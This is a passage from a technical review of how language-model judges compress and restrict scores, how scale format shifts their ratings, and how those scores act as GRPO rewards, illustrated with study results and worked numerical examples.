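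On the learner essays, a longer prompt made compression worse for some traits. The slope for grammar fell from about 0.39 with trait names alone to about 0.26 with full descriptions. All of these slopes partly reflect regression to the mean, because Kucia and colleagues had only one reference score per essay.

### CEOs, job applications and transcribers

In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) had GPT-5-mini rate people instead of texts, scoring the chief executives of the S&P 500 companies from 1 (unsatisfactory) to 5 (outstanding). About 60% got a 3, and almost nobody got a 1. Company appraisals show the same pattern. They typically cluster in the middle category or the one above it, and managers rarely use the lowest two.

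Nobody knows how good these executives were, so the ratings might have been fair. The researchers therefore asked for quintiles, with a 5 for the best 20% of executives and a 1 for the worst 20%. GPT-5-mini put 0.2% in the bottom group and 3.4% in the next. Lack of knowledge may explain some of the clustering, since a model that knew nothing about the executives could sensibly have given everyone a 3, but it can't explain why the average rating was 3.57. When the model rated five executives in one prompt, the scores spread out more, but it still put only 0.8% in the bottom group.

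In a second test, GPT-5-mini wrote job applications at five requested levels of quality, and a separate instance rated them. On the generic scale, the slope of rating on requested quality was 0.73. When the model rated applications one at a time, the fitted line gives the weakest an average of about 2.3 and the strongest close to 5. The model mostly recognized the good applications but rated the weak ones above their requested level. This looks more like avoidance of low scores than general leniency, which would have squeezed the good applications together at the top. But the applications meant to be poor may have been better than requested, in which case some of the higher ratings were correct.

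The third test used a task with a measurable standard, in which workers typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. The rater saw how many images a worker got right on one random page, along with the workers' average (42.5%) and standard deviation (15.5). On the generic scale, GPT-5-mini gave 56.5% of workers the middle rating. When asked for quintiles, it no longer showed clustering or leniency.

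GPT-5-mini also estimated each worker's result on a scale from 0 to 100. Its ratings followed this line almost exactly:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

A worker who scored 80% on the page was rated about 62, and one who scored 20% was rated about 31. The rating equals the page result at 42.5, the average given in the prompt, so the model pulled its ratings toward the average worker rather than the middle of the scale. The line relating ratings to page results has a slope of about 0.53, which means the ratings are compressed. But the line is very close to the best prediction of a worker's full result from one page, so an accurate rater with so little evidence should compress its ratings about this much.

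### Studies with weaker or mixed evidence

Jiao and colleagues found no evident central tendency in the ten models that scored Chinese texts, but slight signs of it in the two human raters. They treated low infit as a sign of central tendency, though infit can also be low because a rater is accurate. The humans' infit values fell below the cut-off of 0.7 for overall scores, but were between 0.72 and 0.97 when the same raters scored task completion, delivery and language use separately. One model, OpenAI o1, fell below the cut-off on language use, with 0.64.

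Ten of the 12 raters were language models, so a tendency they all shared would not have shown up. The texts were also a poor test, because every rater's average overall score on every task was between 2.0 and 4.3 on a 0-to-6 scale, which leaves few texts near the ends. This study gives little reason to think that the models were free of central tendency or that the humans had it.

Sunkavalli provides better evidence against a universal effect. The two-rater check described earlier groups essays by one human's score and compares the judges with the other human. The table shows how the gap between the judges and the second rater changed with essay quality. A negative value means the judges' scores fell relative to the second rater's as the essays improved, which is compression. The second column averages the 11 judges' published severity figures.

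| Essay set | Judges' average score below the human raters | Median change in the gap with quality |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 31% of the score range | −27% of the range |
| 1 | 24% | −14% |
| 2 | 14% | No compression |
| 8 | 8% | +8% |

On sets 7 and 1, all 11 judges compressed the scores. The same calculation with the first human rater in place of a judge gave slopes of the opposite sign, so regression to the mean can't explain the compression. On set 8, a set of long narratives, the judges spread the essays more than the second human rater did. The judges may have exaggerated the differences, or both human raters may have avoided the ends of the scale.

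The sets rank in the same order in both columns, so scores were more compressed where the judges were harsher. The Rasch model predicts this, because harsh judges can't take much off an essay that is already near the bottom of the scale. But compression could also make the judges look harsh, since a judge that doesn't give high scores will have a low average. Four sets are too few to decide between these explanations.

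### Why the results differ

The studies measured different things and used samples with very different amounts of work at the ends of the scale.

| Study | Measure | Control for errors in the reference | Work at the ends of the scale | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Scores at each level, slope | Trained model with the same reference | A third of the sample | GPT-5 avoided both ends |
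| Rao and Callison-Burch | Slope, use of levels | One rater against the other | Almost none at the bottom | Judges avoided the top |
| Jiao and colleagues | Infit | None | Little | No clear sign |
| Sunkavalli, English essays | Gap by essay quality | Second rater | Varied by set | Compression on two of four sets |

Only 97 of the roughly 12,700 clock drawings in the test portion of the survey had a score of 0. In a random sample, GPT-5's trouble with zeros would therefore have affected fewer than 1% of its scores and gone unnoticed in an average. The balanced sample makes the problem visible but may also exaggerate it, because when a score is that rare, a few mislabelled drawings can make up a sizeable share of the zeros.

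The choice of measure can also change the conclusion. In the quintile test, GPT-5-mini's ratings of executives look extremely generous because almost none were in the bottom two groups. For the transcribers, its slope of 0.53 would count as severe compression, yet its ratings were close to the best available. Rao and Callison-Burch found that one of the compressing judges ordered the essays about as well as a single human rater, so a study that used only rank correlation would have missed the compression.

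The age of the models does not seem to explain the disagreement. GPT-5.4 had a larger average error on the clock drawings than the older GPT-5 (0.75 against 0.67) and was much harsher at the top of the scale. In September 2026, Rao and Callison-Burch gave the learner essays to three recent but cheaper models, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. On six of the seven datasets with ordered scales, all three scored below the human raters on average. The same was true when Rao and Callison-Burch asked for more reasoning or switched to each company's more expensive models, though they didn't try any company's flagship model. A lower average than the raters' suggests harshness, which may or may not come with compression.

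### Possible causes

One proposed cause is that language models learned their rating habits from people. Rilke and Sliwka suggest that appraisals and public writing about leaders are mostly positive, so a model without a clear standard defaults to favourable or moderate ratings. This explanation fits the ratings of executives well, but not those of the learner essays, where human raters almost never gave a 1 and one LLM judge gave hundreds. It could still hold if models learned different habits for different kinds of work, but it would then predict little until someone measured the human habits in each field.

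Zhang and colleagues propose, more specifically, that models may pick up people's reluctance to give extreme ratings when developers train them on human judgments of which responses are better. If so, the same model should avoid the ends of the scale less before such training. That is hard to test, because a model may not be able to act as a judge before it is trained. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) compared models before and after instruction training for a different purpose, and found that the untrained versions could not carry out a rubric judgment at all. Any difference between the versions would therefore reflect both rating habits and the ability to follow a rubric. A fairer test would be to train copies of one model on preference data that differ only in how often people used extreme ratings.

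The test without medical terms checked another possible explanation, that words like "cognitive screening" make a model cautious. If so, removing them should have produced more 0s and 5s. But GPT-5 scored about the same share of zeros correctly, and its share of fives fell from 22% to 5%, which is good evidence against this explanation.

A judge might also overuse certain numbers, such as 4, whatever they stand for. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) describes a test that reverses the scale, so that a low number means good work, and converts the scores back before comparing them. A judge that overuses 4 would then score more harshly. But a judge that avoids both 1 and 5 would avoid them on the reversed scale too, so this test can't detect a symmetrical central tendency. Replacing the numbers with words would be more informative.

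The best-supported explanation is that human raters follow conventions that the rubric doesn't state. The grammar levels for the learner essays differ only in words such as "many", "some" and "minimal". Trained raters know how many errors a typical learner makes, but a judge that interprets "some errors" by the standard of native writing will put most learners near the bottom. This explanation predicts harsh scores. It also predicts compressed scores, because learners' essays fall within a narrow part of a scale that extends up to native writing.

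Rao and Callison-Burch found other signs of such conventions. Two sets of chatbot replies were rated using the same description of an "engaging" reply. The judges scored 0.73 to 1.03 levels below the human raters on the set where the raters gave the top level more freely, and at most 0.31 below on the other. In another dataset, two of three raters gave the top level for factual accuracy to an answer claiming that an SD card needs no power supply, while every judge gave it a lower level. The raters had evidently applied "entirely accurate" more loosely than its wording, and the judges were correct under the rubric to withhold the top score.

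If missing conventions are the problem, examples with human scores should help. They helped GPT-5 with fives, but much less with zeros. *MADRAG* (2026), a system for scoring essays, looks up similar essays with known scores before it grades a new one. On essays that at least one human gave the lowest or highest possible score, its average error was about 1.0 point, compared with more than 1.5 for a single model without examples. Having several agents debate the score without examples helped much less.

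One counterexample is Perplexity's Decider, a classifier based on an open-weight language model. It received the same descriptions of the learner essays and no examples. One of its two versions gave the same score as the human label 51.0% of the time, about as often as the two raters agreed with each other. Its developers trained it on many labelled datasets, but none of those they list contains these essays. Even so, it gave a 4 or 5 only 11% of the time, so it came close to the raters' typical score but used the top of the scale less than they did.

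No experiment has separated missing conventions from the other causes on these essays. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest adding a sample essay for each level and rewriting the grammar scale in terms of visible features. They also suggest giving the same instructions to untrained readers. If those readers scored as harshly as the judges, the instructions would explain the harshness, rather than anything peculiar to language models.

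Finally, a judge may be hedging because it is unsure. Hedging should pull scores toward the average quality of the work, and more strongly when the evidence is weaker. GPT-5-mini's scores for the transcribers fit the first prediction when it had the average and how much workers varied. The second would be easy to test by showing the model more pages, since its slope should rise and reach 1 once it has all ten. Hedging is a poor explanation for the learner essays, because the judges scored most of them well below the raters' average. Hedging could produce those scores only if the judges also greatly underestimated how well learners write, so the missing conventions would still be part of the explanation.

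## Restricted range: unused categories, few distinct scores and the choice of scale

On the clock drawings, GPT-5 gave too few 0s and 5s, a pattern called central tendency. Other judges give scores mostly in the upper or lower part of the scale, or spread them widely but use only a few of the available numbers. A judge may also score the same text differently when the prompt asks for a number from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 5.

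### Level, range and the number of distinct scores

*Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) compared scores from 33 judge configurations with workers' ratings of the same responses on a nine-point scale. Claude Opus 4.7 was severe, averaging 3.23 points below the workers and scoring 86% of responses lower than the worker did. A fine-tuned judge was lenient, averaging 1.21 points above the workers. Llama 3.3 70B averaged only 0.91 points above them but gave nearly the same score to every response, which is an extreme case of restricted range.

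GPT-OSS-120B showed milder range restriction and no leniency. Its average was within 0.12 points of the workers', but its standard deviation was 83% of theirs. Its scores clustered near 7, well above the midpoint of 5, so Saal and colleagues would call this restriction of range, not central tendency. The study counted scores of 7 or more as acceptable, and by that threshold the judge accepted 78.4% of responses and the workers accepted 61.1%.

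The spread of a judge's scores doesn't show how many different scores it uses. Suppose each of these three invented judges gives its listed scores equally often to a large batch of essays:

| Scores used | Standard deviation | Distinct scores | Tie rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 5 | 2.00 | 2 | 50% |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 1.41 | 5 | 20% |
| 3.8, 3.9, 4.0, 4.1, 4.2 | 0.14 | 5 | 20% |

The tie rate is the share of response pairs with identical scores. In a large batch, it equals the sum of the squares of each score's share of the responses. The third judge has by far the narrowest range but no more ties than the second. The first judge has the widest spread and the most ties.

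Counting the scores a judge uses can mislead when some are rare. A judge that gives a 4 to 90% of essays and each of the other four scores to 2.5% uses all five scores, but its tie rate is 81%. Dividing 1 by the tie rate gives an effective number of scores. This is 1.2 for this judge, and it matches the plain count for the three judges in the table.

In *Same Judgment, Different Scores* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini scored 2,284 answers from 0 to 5 and gave 78.9% of them a 5. At least 62% of all pairs of answers were therefore tied, and the effective number of scores was at most 1.6. Many of these ties may be correct, since about half the answers were to maths or science problems, where two right answers can both deserve full marks.

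### Disordered thresholds

Rasch thresholds are the points where neighbouring scores are equally likely. They normally rise along the scale, so a 4 takes more quality than a 3. If a threshold is lower than the one before it, the two are disordered, and the category between them is never the most likely score at any level of quality, though the judge can still use it.

The neutral judge in the earlier examples had thresholds at −2, −0.7, 0.7 and 2 logits. Swapping the middle two gives −2, 0.7, −0.7 and 2. A 3 is now more likely than a 2 only for work above 0.7 logits, and more likely than a 4 only for work below −0.7, so it is never more likely than both. For work at 0 logits, the probability of a 3 falls from 47% to 18%, while a 2 and a 4 each have a probability of 36%.

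Disordered thresholds mean that the judge tends to skip the category between them. They do not mean that a 4 indicates worse work than a 3, because the expected score still rises with quality. They are not a form of compression either. The expected gap between works at 0 and 1 logits grows from 0.71 to 0.94 points after the swap, because the judge moves more abruptly from low scores to high ones.

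Sachdeva and Boudol checked the thresholds for their ten hate speech questions, using nine models' answers about 5,990 comments. Nine of the questions had five possible answers. The thresholds were in order for sentiment, respect, humiliation and attacking or defending a group. The questions about insults and about a group's status each had one disordered step. For dehumanization, violence and genocide, the thresholds had no overall order.

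The models nevertheless agreed well on some of these questions. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was .758 for violence and .723 for dehumanization, compared with .697 and .553 among people. It was only .547 for genocide. The question about attacking or defending had almost the same alpha as violence, at .759, but only the attack question had ordered thresholds. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee that all five answers work as separate levels, although the comparison is not exact because the agreement figures come from the smaller set of 70 comments.

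One likely reason is that a comment either calls for violence or doesn't. If the models mostly choose answers near the two ends, they can agree closely while hardly using the middle. Human ratings have this problem too. When the dataset's creators built their scale from human ratings, they merged the five answers into two for violence, dehumanization, genocide and status. Sachdeva and Boudol recommend testing a scale on a pilot sample of judges and merging neighbouring answers where the thresholds are disordered. But the same merging may not suit both people and models, since the human scale also needed fewer answers for humiliation, where the models' thresholds were in order.

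### How the printed scale changes scores

A judge that gives a text 4 out of 5 may not give it 80 out of 100. *Change the Number, Change the Answer* (2026) tested five models on three text-scoring tasks and found that changing the format, range or sign of the scale moved scores by about 0.10 on average, after conversion to a common scale from 0 to 1, and put roughly 20% of texts in a different category. Toxicity scores changed most, especially when the scale included negative numbers. Toxicity runs from none to a lot, so it's unclear what a negative score would mean. Adding a rubric did not make the scores more stable.

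Kim and colleagues had GPT-5-mini score the same answers on 13 scales, keeping the criteria and the rest of the prompt the same. They converted all scores to a 0-to-100 range and compared the other 12 scales with the 0-to-5 scale. The score moved by more than 10 points in 14.2% of cases and by more than 20 in 5.7%. The share that moved by more than 10 points averaged 19.9% for tasks such as judging writing and 11.8% for tasks with checkable answers.

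Some of these scores would have changed even if the judge had scored the answers twice on the same scale. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* therefore compares the disagreement between a normal and a reversed scale with the disagreement between repeated judgments on an unchanged scale. But this ordinary variation is a poor explanation for the largest effects that Kim and colleagues found. The next table compares results on some unusual ranges with results on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over six sets of tasks.

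| Range in the prompt | Scores that moved more than 10 points |
|---|---|
| 6.0 to 7.0 | 16.0% |
| 6.2 to 7.2 | 81.5% |
| 3.0 to 4.0 | 15.9% |
| 3.7 to 4.7 | 59.2% |
| 1.3 to 2.04 | 12.1% |

On the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the judge gave a 7.0 in 58.5% of cases, which converts to only 80 out of 100, although the same judge usually gave full marks on the 0-to-5 scale. The range from 1.3 to 2.04 caused little trouble because the judge often chose 2.0, which converts to 95. The figure for 3.7 to 4.7 is less reliable because the judge's most common score there was 4.6, exactly 10 points below full marks after conversion, so many cases lie right at the cut-off. Only 22.7% moved by more than 20 points.

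The judge could give the top score when it had clear instructions. Kim and colleagues told it to give the stated maximum to any fully correct or excellent response. On a set of maths problems with the range from 6.2 to 7.2, the share of scores that moved by more than 10 points fell from 64.8% to 3.2%. On open-ended questions, the share fell only from 97.1% to 71.6%, probably because it is harder to say when such an answer deserves full marks.

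The effect of scale varied widely among other judges. Switching from the 0-to-5 scale to a range from 0.74 to 1.48 moved 5.3% of Qwen3.7-Plus's scores by more than 10 points, 12.7% of GPT-5.4's and 94.0% of Llama 3.1 70B's. Llama's scores still separated correct from incorrect answers fairly well, with an 89% chance that a correct answer scored higher than an incorrect one. A change of scale can therefore badly distort a judge's absolute scores even if the judge orders answers well.

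Sometimes the ordering changes too. Fujinuma (2025), in *Contrastive Decoding Mitigates Score Range Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, numbered the same five-point scale in four ways and had small models score the coherence of news summaries. The table gives the rank correlations with human scores.

| Judge | 0 to 4 | 1 to 5 | 2 to 6 | 3 to 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | .384 | .309 | .257 | .426 |
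| Qwen2.5 7B | .245 | .370 | .355 | .349 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | .452 | .468 | .313 | .336 |

The best numbering depended on the judge. Llama 3.1 8B did best on the unusual scale from 3 to 7, while both Qwen models did best on the usual one from 1 to 5.

Li, Dou and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, kept five levels but changed their labels and order. On 2,780 responses, listing the levels from 5 down to 1 changed 23.6% of GPT-4o's scores and 46.2% of Qwen3-8B's. Using letter grades as labels changed 18.2% of GPT-4o's scores, and using Roman numerals changed 16.5%. They set the sampling temperature to 0, so randomness should explain few of these changes.

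Most of the changes were small. Reversing the order changed GPT-4o's scores by an average of 0.29 points overall, or 1.2 points among the scores that changed. The rank correlation with human scores rose slightly, from .567 to .584, so the judge was no worse at ordering the responses.

### Preferred numbers and alignment training

Judges' scores could cluster because the models tend to output certain digits or because they tend to assign certain levels of quality. The small models Fujinuma tested show signs of a bias toward certain digits. On a scale from 2 to 6, Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters mostly gave a 4, while Qwen models with 3 and 7 billion mostly gave a 2. The two Qwen models also assigned the highest probability to 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Central tendency can't explain both Qwen results, because 2 is the lowest score on the first scale and the middle of the second.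 Fujinuma counted unreadable replies as the lowest score, which may have added some 2s on the scale from 2 to 6, but this wouldn't affect the probabilities on the scale from 0 to 4.

Larger models seem to favour particular levels of the scale rather than particular digits. In Li, Dou and colleagues' tests, GPT-4o favoured a score of 4, and DeepSeek-V3 gave a 5 to more than half of the responses. Replacing the digits with letters or Roman numerals did not fundamentally change the distribution of scores, except for Qwen3-8B, the smallest judge. If GPT-4o had favoured 4 only because of the digit itself, its preference should have weakened when the scale had no digits.

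*Mitigating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge via Random Number Generation* (2026) measured digit preferences directly by having models produce random numbers. On one task, 4 was the highest possible score and the most common correct one, but all but one judge gave most responses a 3. The models showed little preference for 3 when producing random numbers. Correcting for digit preferences therefore made a 3 even more likely, and the judges performed about as well as before.

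Alignment, which trains a model to follow instructions and match human preferences, may also encourage uneven scoring. *Exploring the Effects of Alignment on Numerical Bias in Large Language Models* (Sato, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested whether it makes models overuse certain numbers by comparing four open models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters each, before and after alignment. The models used a scale from 0 to 9 to score translations, grammar corrections and the difficulty of words. Each model scored every item ten times, and the researchers averaged the results. After alignment, the scores piled up around 8, and their distributions looked similar even when the human scores were distributed differently.

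Sato and colleagues measured the pile-up with kurtosis, which is 0 for a normal distribution and high when most scores are close together and a few are far away. Gemma's kurtosis rose from 0.27 to 128 on translations from English to German. But across all translations, kurtosis rose in only 15 of 28 comparisons, including all seven for Gemma and one for Qwen. For grammar corrections, it rose in all 12.

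Kurtosis is also a poor measure of how many distinct scores a judge uses. A judge that gives an 8 to 98% of texts and a 2 to the rest has a kurtosis of 45, while one that gives each score to half of the texts has a kurtosis of −2, the lowest possible value. Both use only two scores, so judges may still have used few distinct scores in some of the 13 comparisons in which kurtosis fell.

Sato and colleagues point out that unaligned models are weak at following instructions and may have given random scores, which could partly explain the varied scores before alignment. After alignment, the correlation with human scores rose in 32 of the 40 translation and grammar comparisons, so the aligned models were usually better judges despite the pile-ups. Sato and colleagues also found a correlation of −.60 between kurtosis and accuracy, but it compares different languages and datasets as well as different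 models. If most translations in one language are good, an accurate judge will give them similar scores, and its correlation with human scores will tend to be low.

*Auditing Multimodal LLM Raters* suggested that training on human preferences makes models avoid extreme scores. Sato and colleagues' results partly support this, since the aligned models favoured an 8 over a 9, but their scores moved toward the top of the scale rather than the middle. Their study can't separate the effects of instruction training from those of preference training, because the developers of these models don't fully disclose their methods.

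### Does a finer scale add information?

A scale from 0 to 100 can reduce ties, but the extra numbers are useful only if the judge uses them and they follow real differences in quality. Rounding to whole points adds an error with a variance of about 1/12. In the earlier example, essay quality had a variance of 2 and the judge's error had a variance of 0.5, which gave a reliability of 0.80. Rounding this judge's scores lowers the reliability only to 0.77. If the error variance were 0.05, rounding would lower the reliability from 0.98 to 0.94. A finer scale therefore improves reliability more when the judge is accurate.

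Small aligned models seem to gain little from a finer scale. Sato and colleagues compared scales from 1 to 5 and from 1 to 100 on English grammar corrections. The correlations with human scores were .45 on the first scale and .44 on the second for Gemma, .33 on both for Mistral, .25 and .18 for Llama, and .35 and .30 for Qwen. But they averaged ten scores for each correction, and such an average can take 41 values even on the scale from 1 to 5, so averaging had already removed much of the coarseness. A developer who takes a single score could gain more from a finer scale.

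Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, had 12 graduate students and six language models score 150 texts on three scales. They measured agreement between the average human and average model scores with an intraclass correlation, which falls when the two sets of scores differ in level or spread. The correlation was .853 on the 0-to-5 scale, .805 on 0-to-10 and .840 on 0-to-100. The students also agreed with each other slightly less on the 0-to-10 scale, so the models may not be the only reason for the lower correlation there.

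The study allowed fractions on every scale, so it is better evidence about what range a scale should have than about how many levels to offer. Its evidence for recommending 0 to 5 is also weak for any particular task. That scale was best on four of the six sets of texts, but 0 to 100 was best for judging whether sentences had similar meanings, and 0 to 10 was best for chatbot answers. Each set had only 25 texts, so chance could easily have changed how the scales ranked.

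The evidence against very coarse scales is better. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) asked models opinion questions on scales with 2 to 10 points. The models' answers matched the human reference much less well on the two-point scale, while results were fairly stable from four points upward. Judging a text differs from answering a survey, though, because a judge has to separate responses that may be very similar.

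A direct test would be to have a judge rescore, from 0 to 100, all the responses it gave a 4 out of 5. If the new scores correlated with human scores within this group, the finer scale would have added information. If they didn't, the judge would only be breaking ties at random.

### False interactions in bias audits

Bounded scales can also mislead researchers who test judges for bias. In a typical audit, they change a detail such as an applicant's name and leave the rest of the application the same. They may then test for an interaction, meaning that the penalty for belonging to a group depends on the quality of the application.

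Suppose the neutral judge from the earlier examples treats applicants from one group as if their applications were 1 logit worse, whatever their quality. For an application of quality 0, the expected score drops from 3.00 to 2.29, a penalty of 0.71 points. For an application of quality 3, it drops from 4.68 to 4.30, a penalty of 0.38 points. The second penalty is smaller entirely because of the scale's ceiling, but an analyst who compares average scores might conclude that the judge is less biased against strong applicants. The scale's floor shrinks the penalty for weak applicants in the same way.

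The ceiling can also hide a real interaction. If the judge penalized the strong applicants by 1.6 logits and the average ones by 1, both groups would lose about 0.71 points, and the bias would look uniform. An interaction in which the bias reverses direction is safer evidence, because stretching or squeezing the scale can't turn a penalty into an advantage.

A larger sample only makes the estimate of the misleading difference more precise. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) warns more generally that treating ordered categories as evenly spaced numbers can reverse estimated effects, regardless of sample size. The many-facet Rasch model avoids the problem in this example because it tests whether the penalty is constant in logits. But if an employer interviews everyone who scores above 4.5, the penalty in points also matters, so the audit should report it in both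 points and logits.

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested whether seeing an earlier score changes a judge's own score on a scale that ends at 5. Scores tended to fall, and they fell more when they had started near 5. A ceiling could produce this pattern, since a score near the top has little room to rise. To check for a ceiling effect, the researchers looked separately at 60 combinations of model and task away from the ceiling. Scores fell in 50 of them, and the average change across all 60 was a drop of 0.23 points, so the ceiling can't fully explain the fall in scores.

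The choice of analysis can change an audit's result even more. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026) looked for biases that appear only when certain attributes occur together. A method that varied one attribute at a time flagged 247 to 358 cases in individual answers, depending on the model. Only 3% of the cases it flagged also passed a stricter test, which separates true interactions from the sum of the separate effects. The stricter test flagged 24 to 106 cases in individual answers and 14 to 41 in scale scores.

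However, not every change of format produces an interaction. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) followed up earlier results in which bias had opposite signs in rankings and ratings. Its main estimate of the interaction between format and group was 0.01, with a 95% interval from −0.15 to 0.17. Because that interval is wide enough to include the original reversal, the paper relies on a separate equivalence test. The test limited any difference to 0.084 points, just inside the preset margin of 0.090, which leaves little room for a reversal as large as the original.

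## Compressed scores as rewards in training

Training algorithms mostly use differences in score between responses to the same prompt, so a judge that scores everything too high can still supply good rewards. The effect of a narrow score range depends on the algorithm. One popular method rescales the differences, which completely undoes some kinds of compression but also magnifies small errors.

### How GRPO uses scores

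Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) works with groups of responses to the same prompt. The model in training, known as the policy, writes several responses, and a judge or another source of rewards scores each one. The algorithm then computes an advantage for each response, which *SCOPE-RL* (2026) writes as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Advantages further from zero have a stronger effect. Many versions add a penalty, the KL term, that keeps the policy close to the model it started from.

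*From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li et al., 2026) gives an example of a group with eight rewards: six of 0.8, one of 0.6 and one of 0. The mean is 0.675 and the standard deviation is 0.263. The table shows the advantages for these rewards, for the same rewards after a linear squeeze that replaces each reward x with 0.7 + 0.1x, and for the squeezed rewards rounded to one decimal.

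| Rewards | Advantage of the six best | Advantage of the seventh | Advantage of the eighth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: 0.8, 0.6, 0 | 0.47 | −0.28 | −2.56 |
| Squeezed: 0.78, 0.76, 0.70 | 0.47 | −0.28 | −2.56 |
| Squeezed and rounded: 0.8, 0.8, 0.7 | 0.38 | 0.38 | −2.65 |

Compressing the scores to a tenth of their original spread shrinks every difference and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages stay the same. In practice they change slightly, because programmers often add a small constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, as *Correct Is Not Enough* (Han, Shi and colleagues, 2026) does. The change only matters when the spread of rewards is not much larger than the constant.

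Rounding ties the seventh response with six better ones and changes its advantage from −0.28 to 0.38, so training makes this response more likely even though its unrounded score is below average.

Random error can do similar damage even without ties. Suppose the judge's scores contain error with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the squeeze does not shrink this error. On the original rewards, the seventh response would outscore any given one of the six better responses 0.2% of the time. After the squeeze, the gap is 0.02 and it would do so 39% of the time. Compression therefore harms GRPO when it creates ties or leaves errors large compared with the remaining spread.

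If all the responses in a group get the same score, the standard deviation is zero and the advantage formula is undefined. Implementations usually set every advantage to zero in this case, so the group provides no signal about which responses are better. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested training on 190 maths problems that a model had solved either in all of 512 attempts or in none. The advantages vanished and the KL term dominated the updates, so training on these problems mainly kept the policy near its starting point.

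### When a linear squeeze still matters

Some methods, such as Dr. GRPO (described in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, 2025), subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In the example, Dr. GRPO's advantages are 0.125, −0.075 and −0.675, and the squeeze divides each by ten.

A developer could fix this by multiplying all rewards by ten, but only if the judge compresses every prompt's scores equally, which judges often don't. The lenient judge in the Rasch example spread good works only about a quarter as far apart as weak ones. With such a judge, multiplying by ten would still leave prompts that the policy already answers well with much less influence on training than prompts it answers badly. Dividing by the standard deviation removes this imbalance.

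GRPO can't undo compression in just one part of a reward, because it adds the parts together before normalizing the total. Suppose one response is best on accuracy and worst on style, and another is the reverse. If both scores run from 0 to 1, each response has a total of 1. If the judge compresses style scores into the range from 0.9 to 1, the totals become 1.9 and 1, and style hardly counts. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) gives the example of a text-similarity score that can exceed 0.9 whether a response has one mistake or ten. The paper proposes normalizing each criterion within the group before combining them.

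### Ties in rubric rewards

Zhang and colleagues use two statistics to measure reward resolution, which is how many of the quality differences within a group show up as differences in reward. The first is the tie rate, the share of response pairs in a group that get the same reward, averaged over groups. In the example, the six 0.8s form 15 of the 28 possible pairs, so the tie rate is 54%. The squeeze and rounding raise it to 75%. The second is the uniform-group rate, the share of groups in which every response gets the same reward. Neither statistic shows whether the differences are correct, so a judge that gave random scores from 0 to 100 would do very well on both.

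The researchers used GRPO to train two small models, with 1.5 and 1.7 billion parameters, to answer medical and scientific questions. Each question had its own list of weighted criteria. A judge checked each criterion separately, giving either a true/false verdict or a rating from 0 to 10, and the reward was a weighted sum of the results. Combining two models, two judges and two subjects gave eight training settings. A larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, then graded each trained model on two tests.

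With true/false verdicts, 26% to 38% of pairs were tied and 3% to 8% of groups were uniform. Adding up several criteria had already produced fairly varied rewards. Ratings lowered the tie rate in all eight settings and the uniform-group rate in seven. They also raised the mean test score in 10 of 16 comparisons, but the benefit depended on the judge.

| Judge during training | Comparisons in which ratings did better | Average change in test score (0 to 1 scale) |
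|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 3 of 8 | +0.004 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 7 of 8 | +0.011 |

If ratings made no difference, they would still win at least 10 of 16 independent comparisons 23% of the time. The result for GPT-OSS-20B is more convincing, since chance alone would produce seven or more wins out of eight only 4% of the time. However, the comparisons are not fully independent, because each trained model took two tests. GPT-OSS-20B also belongs to the same family as the model that graded the tests, so the trained models may have learned preferences that GPT-OSS-20B shares with the grader. In a further check with a 7-billion-parameter policy, ratings did better on three of four tests.

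Using ratings did not consistently improve the judgments. Zhang and colleagues compared the judgments with labels from three stronger models. GPT-OSS-20B was less accurate with ratings in all four of its settings, even though ratings helped training most with this judge. Ratings were more repeatable in seven of the eight settings, but the measure is biased towards them because it counts a change from 7 to 8 as 90% agreement and a change from true to false as no agreement.

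Other results from the study suggest that ties may do little harm. When GPT-OSS-20B gave true/false verdicts on the 1.7-billion-parameter model's medical answers without writing a critique first, the tie rate was 69%, compared with 35% with critiques, and 39% of groups were uniform, compared with 6%. Yet the test scores were almost the same, at 0.262 and 0.323 without critiques and 0.261 and 0.321 with them. Many of the tied answers may have been equally good, or the remaining groups may have provided enough training signal.

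Test scores did fall in another setting with many ties. When the smaller judge checked all the criteria for the same policy's science answers in one call, the tie rate rose from 26% to 64% and the uniform-group rate from 3% to 34%. One test score fell from 0.558 to 0.547 and the other from 0.516 to 0.494. But checking criteria together also made judgments less accurate in seven of the eight settings, so the lost resolution may not be the cause. All these tie figures come from the first 80 training steps of a single run, while the test scores are averages over several runs.

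### A judge that gives almost everything full marks

If the judge's score is the whole reward, a constant score gives every response in a group the same reward. Han and colleagues analyse a case where the score is only part of the reward. In their system, one model writes a plan, a second model uses it to write an answer, and a program checks the answer. Training changes only the first model. Half of the reward depends on whether the answer is correct. The other half is the judge's quality score for the plan multiplied by the plan's uplift, which is the increase in the second model's success rate over having no plan.

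Suppose a judge gives every plan in a group the same quality score, c. The expected reward is then

0.5 × (1 + c) × success rate with the plan − 0.5 × c × success rate without a plan

The second term is the same for every plan in the group, so subtracting the group mean removes it. The factor 0.5 × (1 + c) is also the same for every plan, and dividing by the standard deviation removes it, apart from the effect of the small constant. The remaining differences between plans come only from the success rate, so the judge adds no information.

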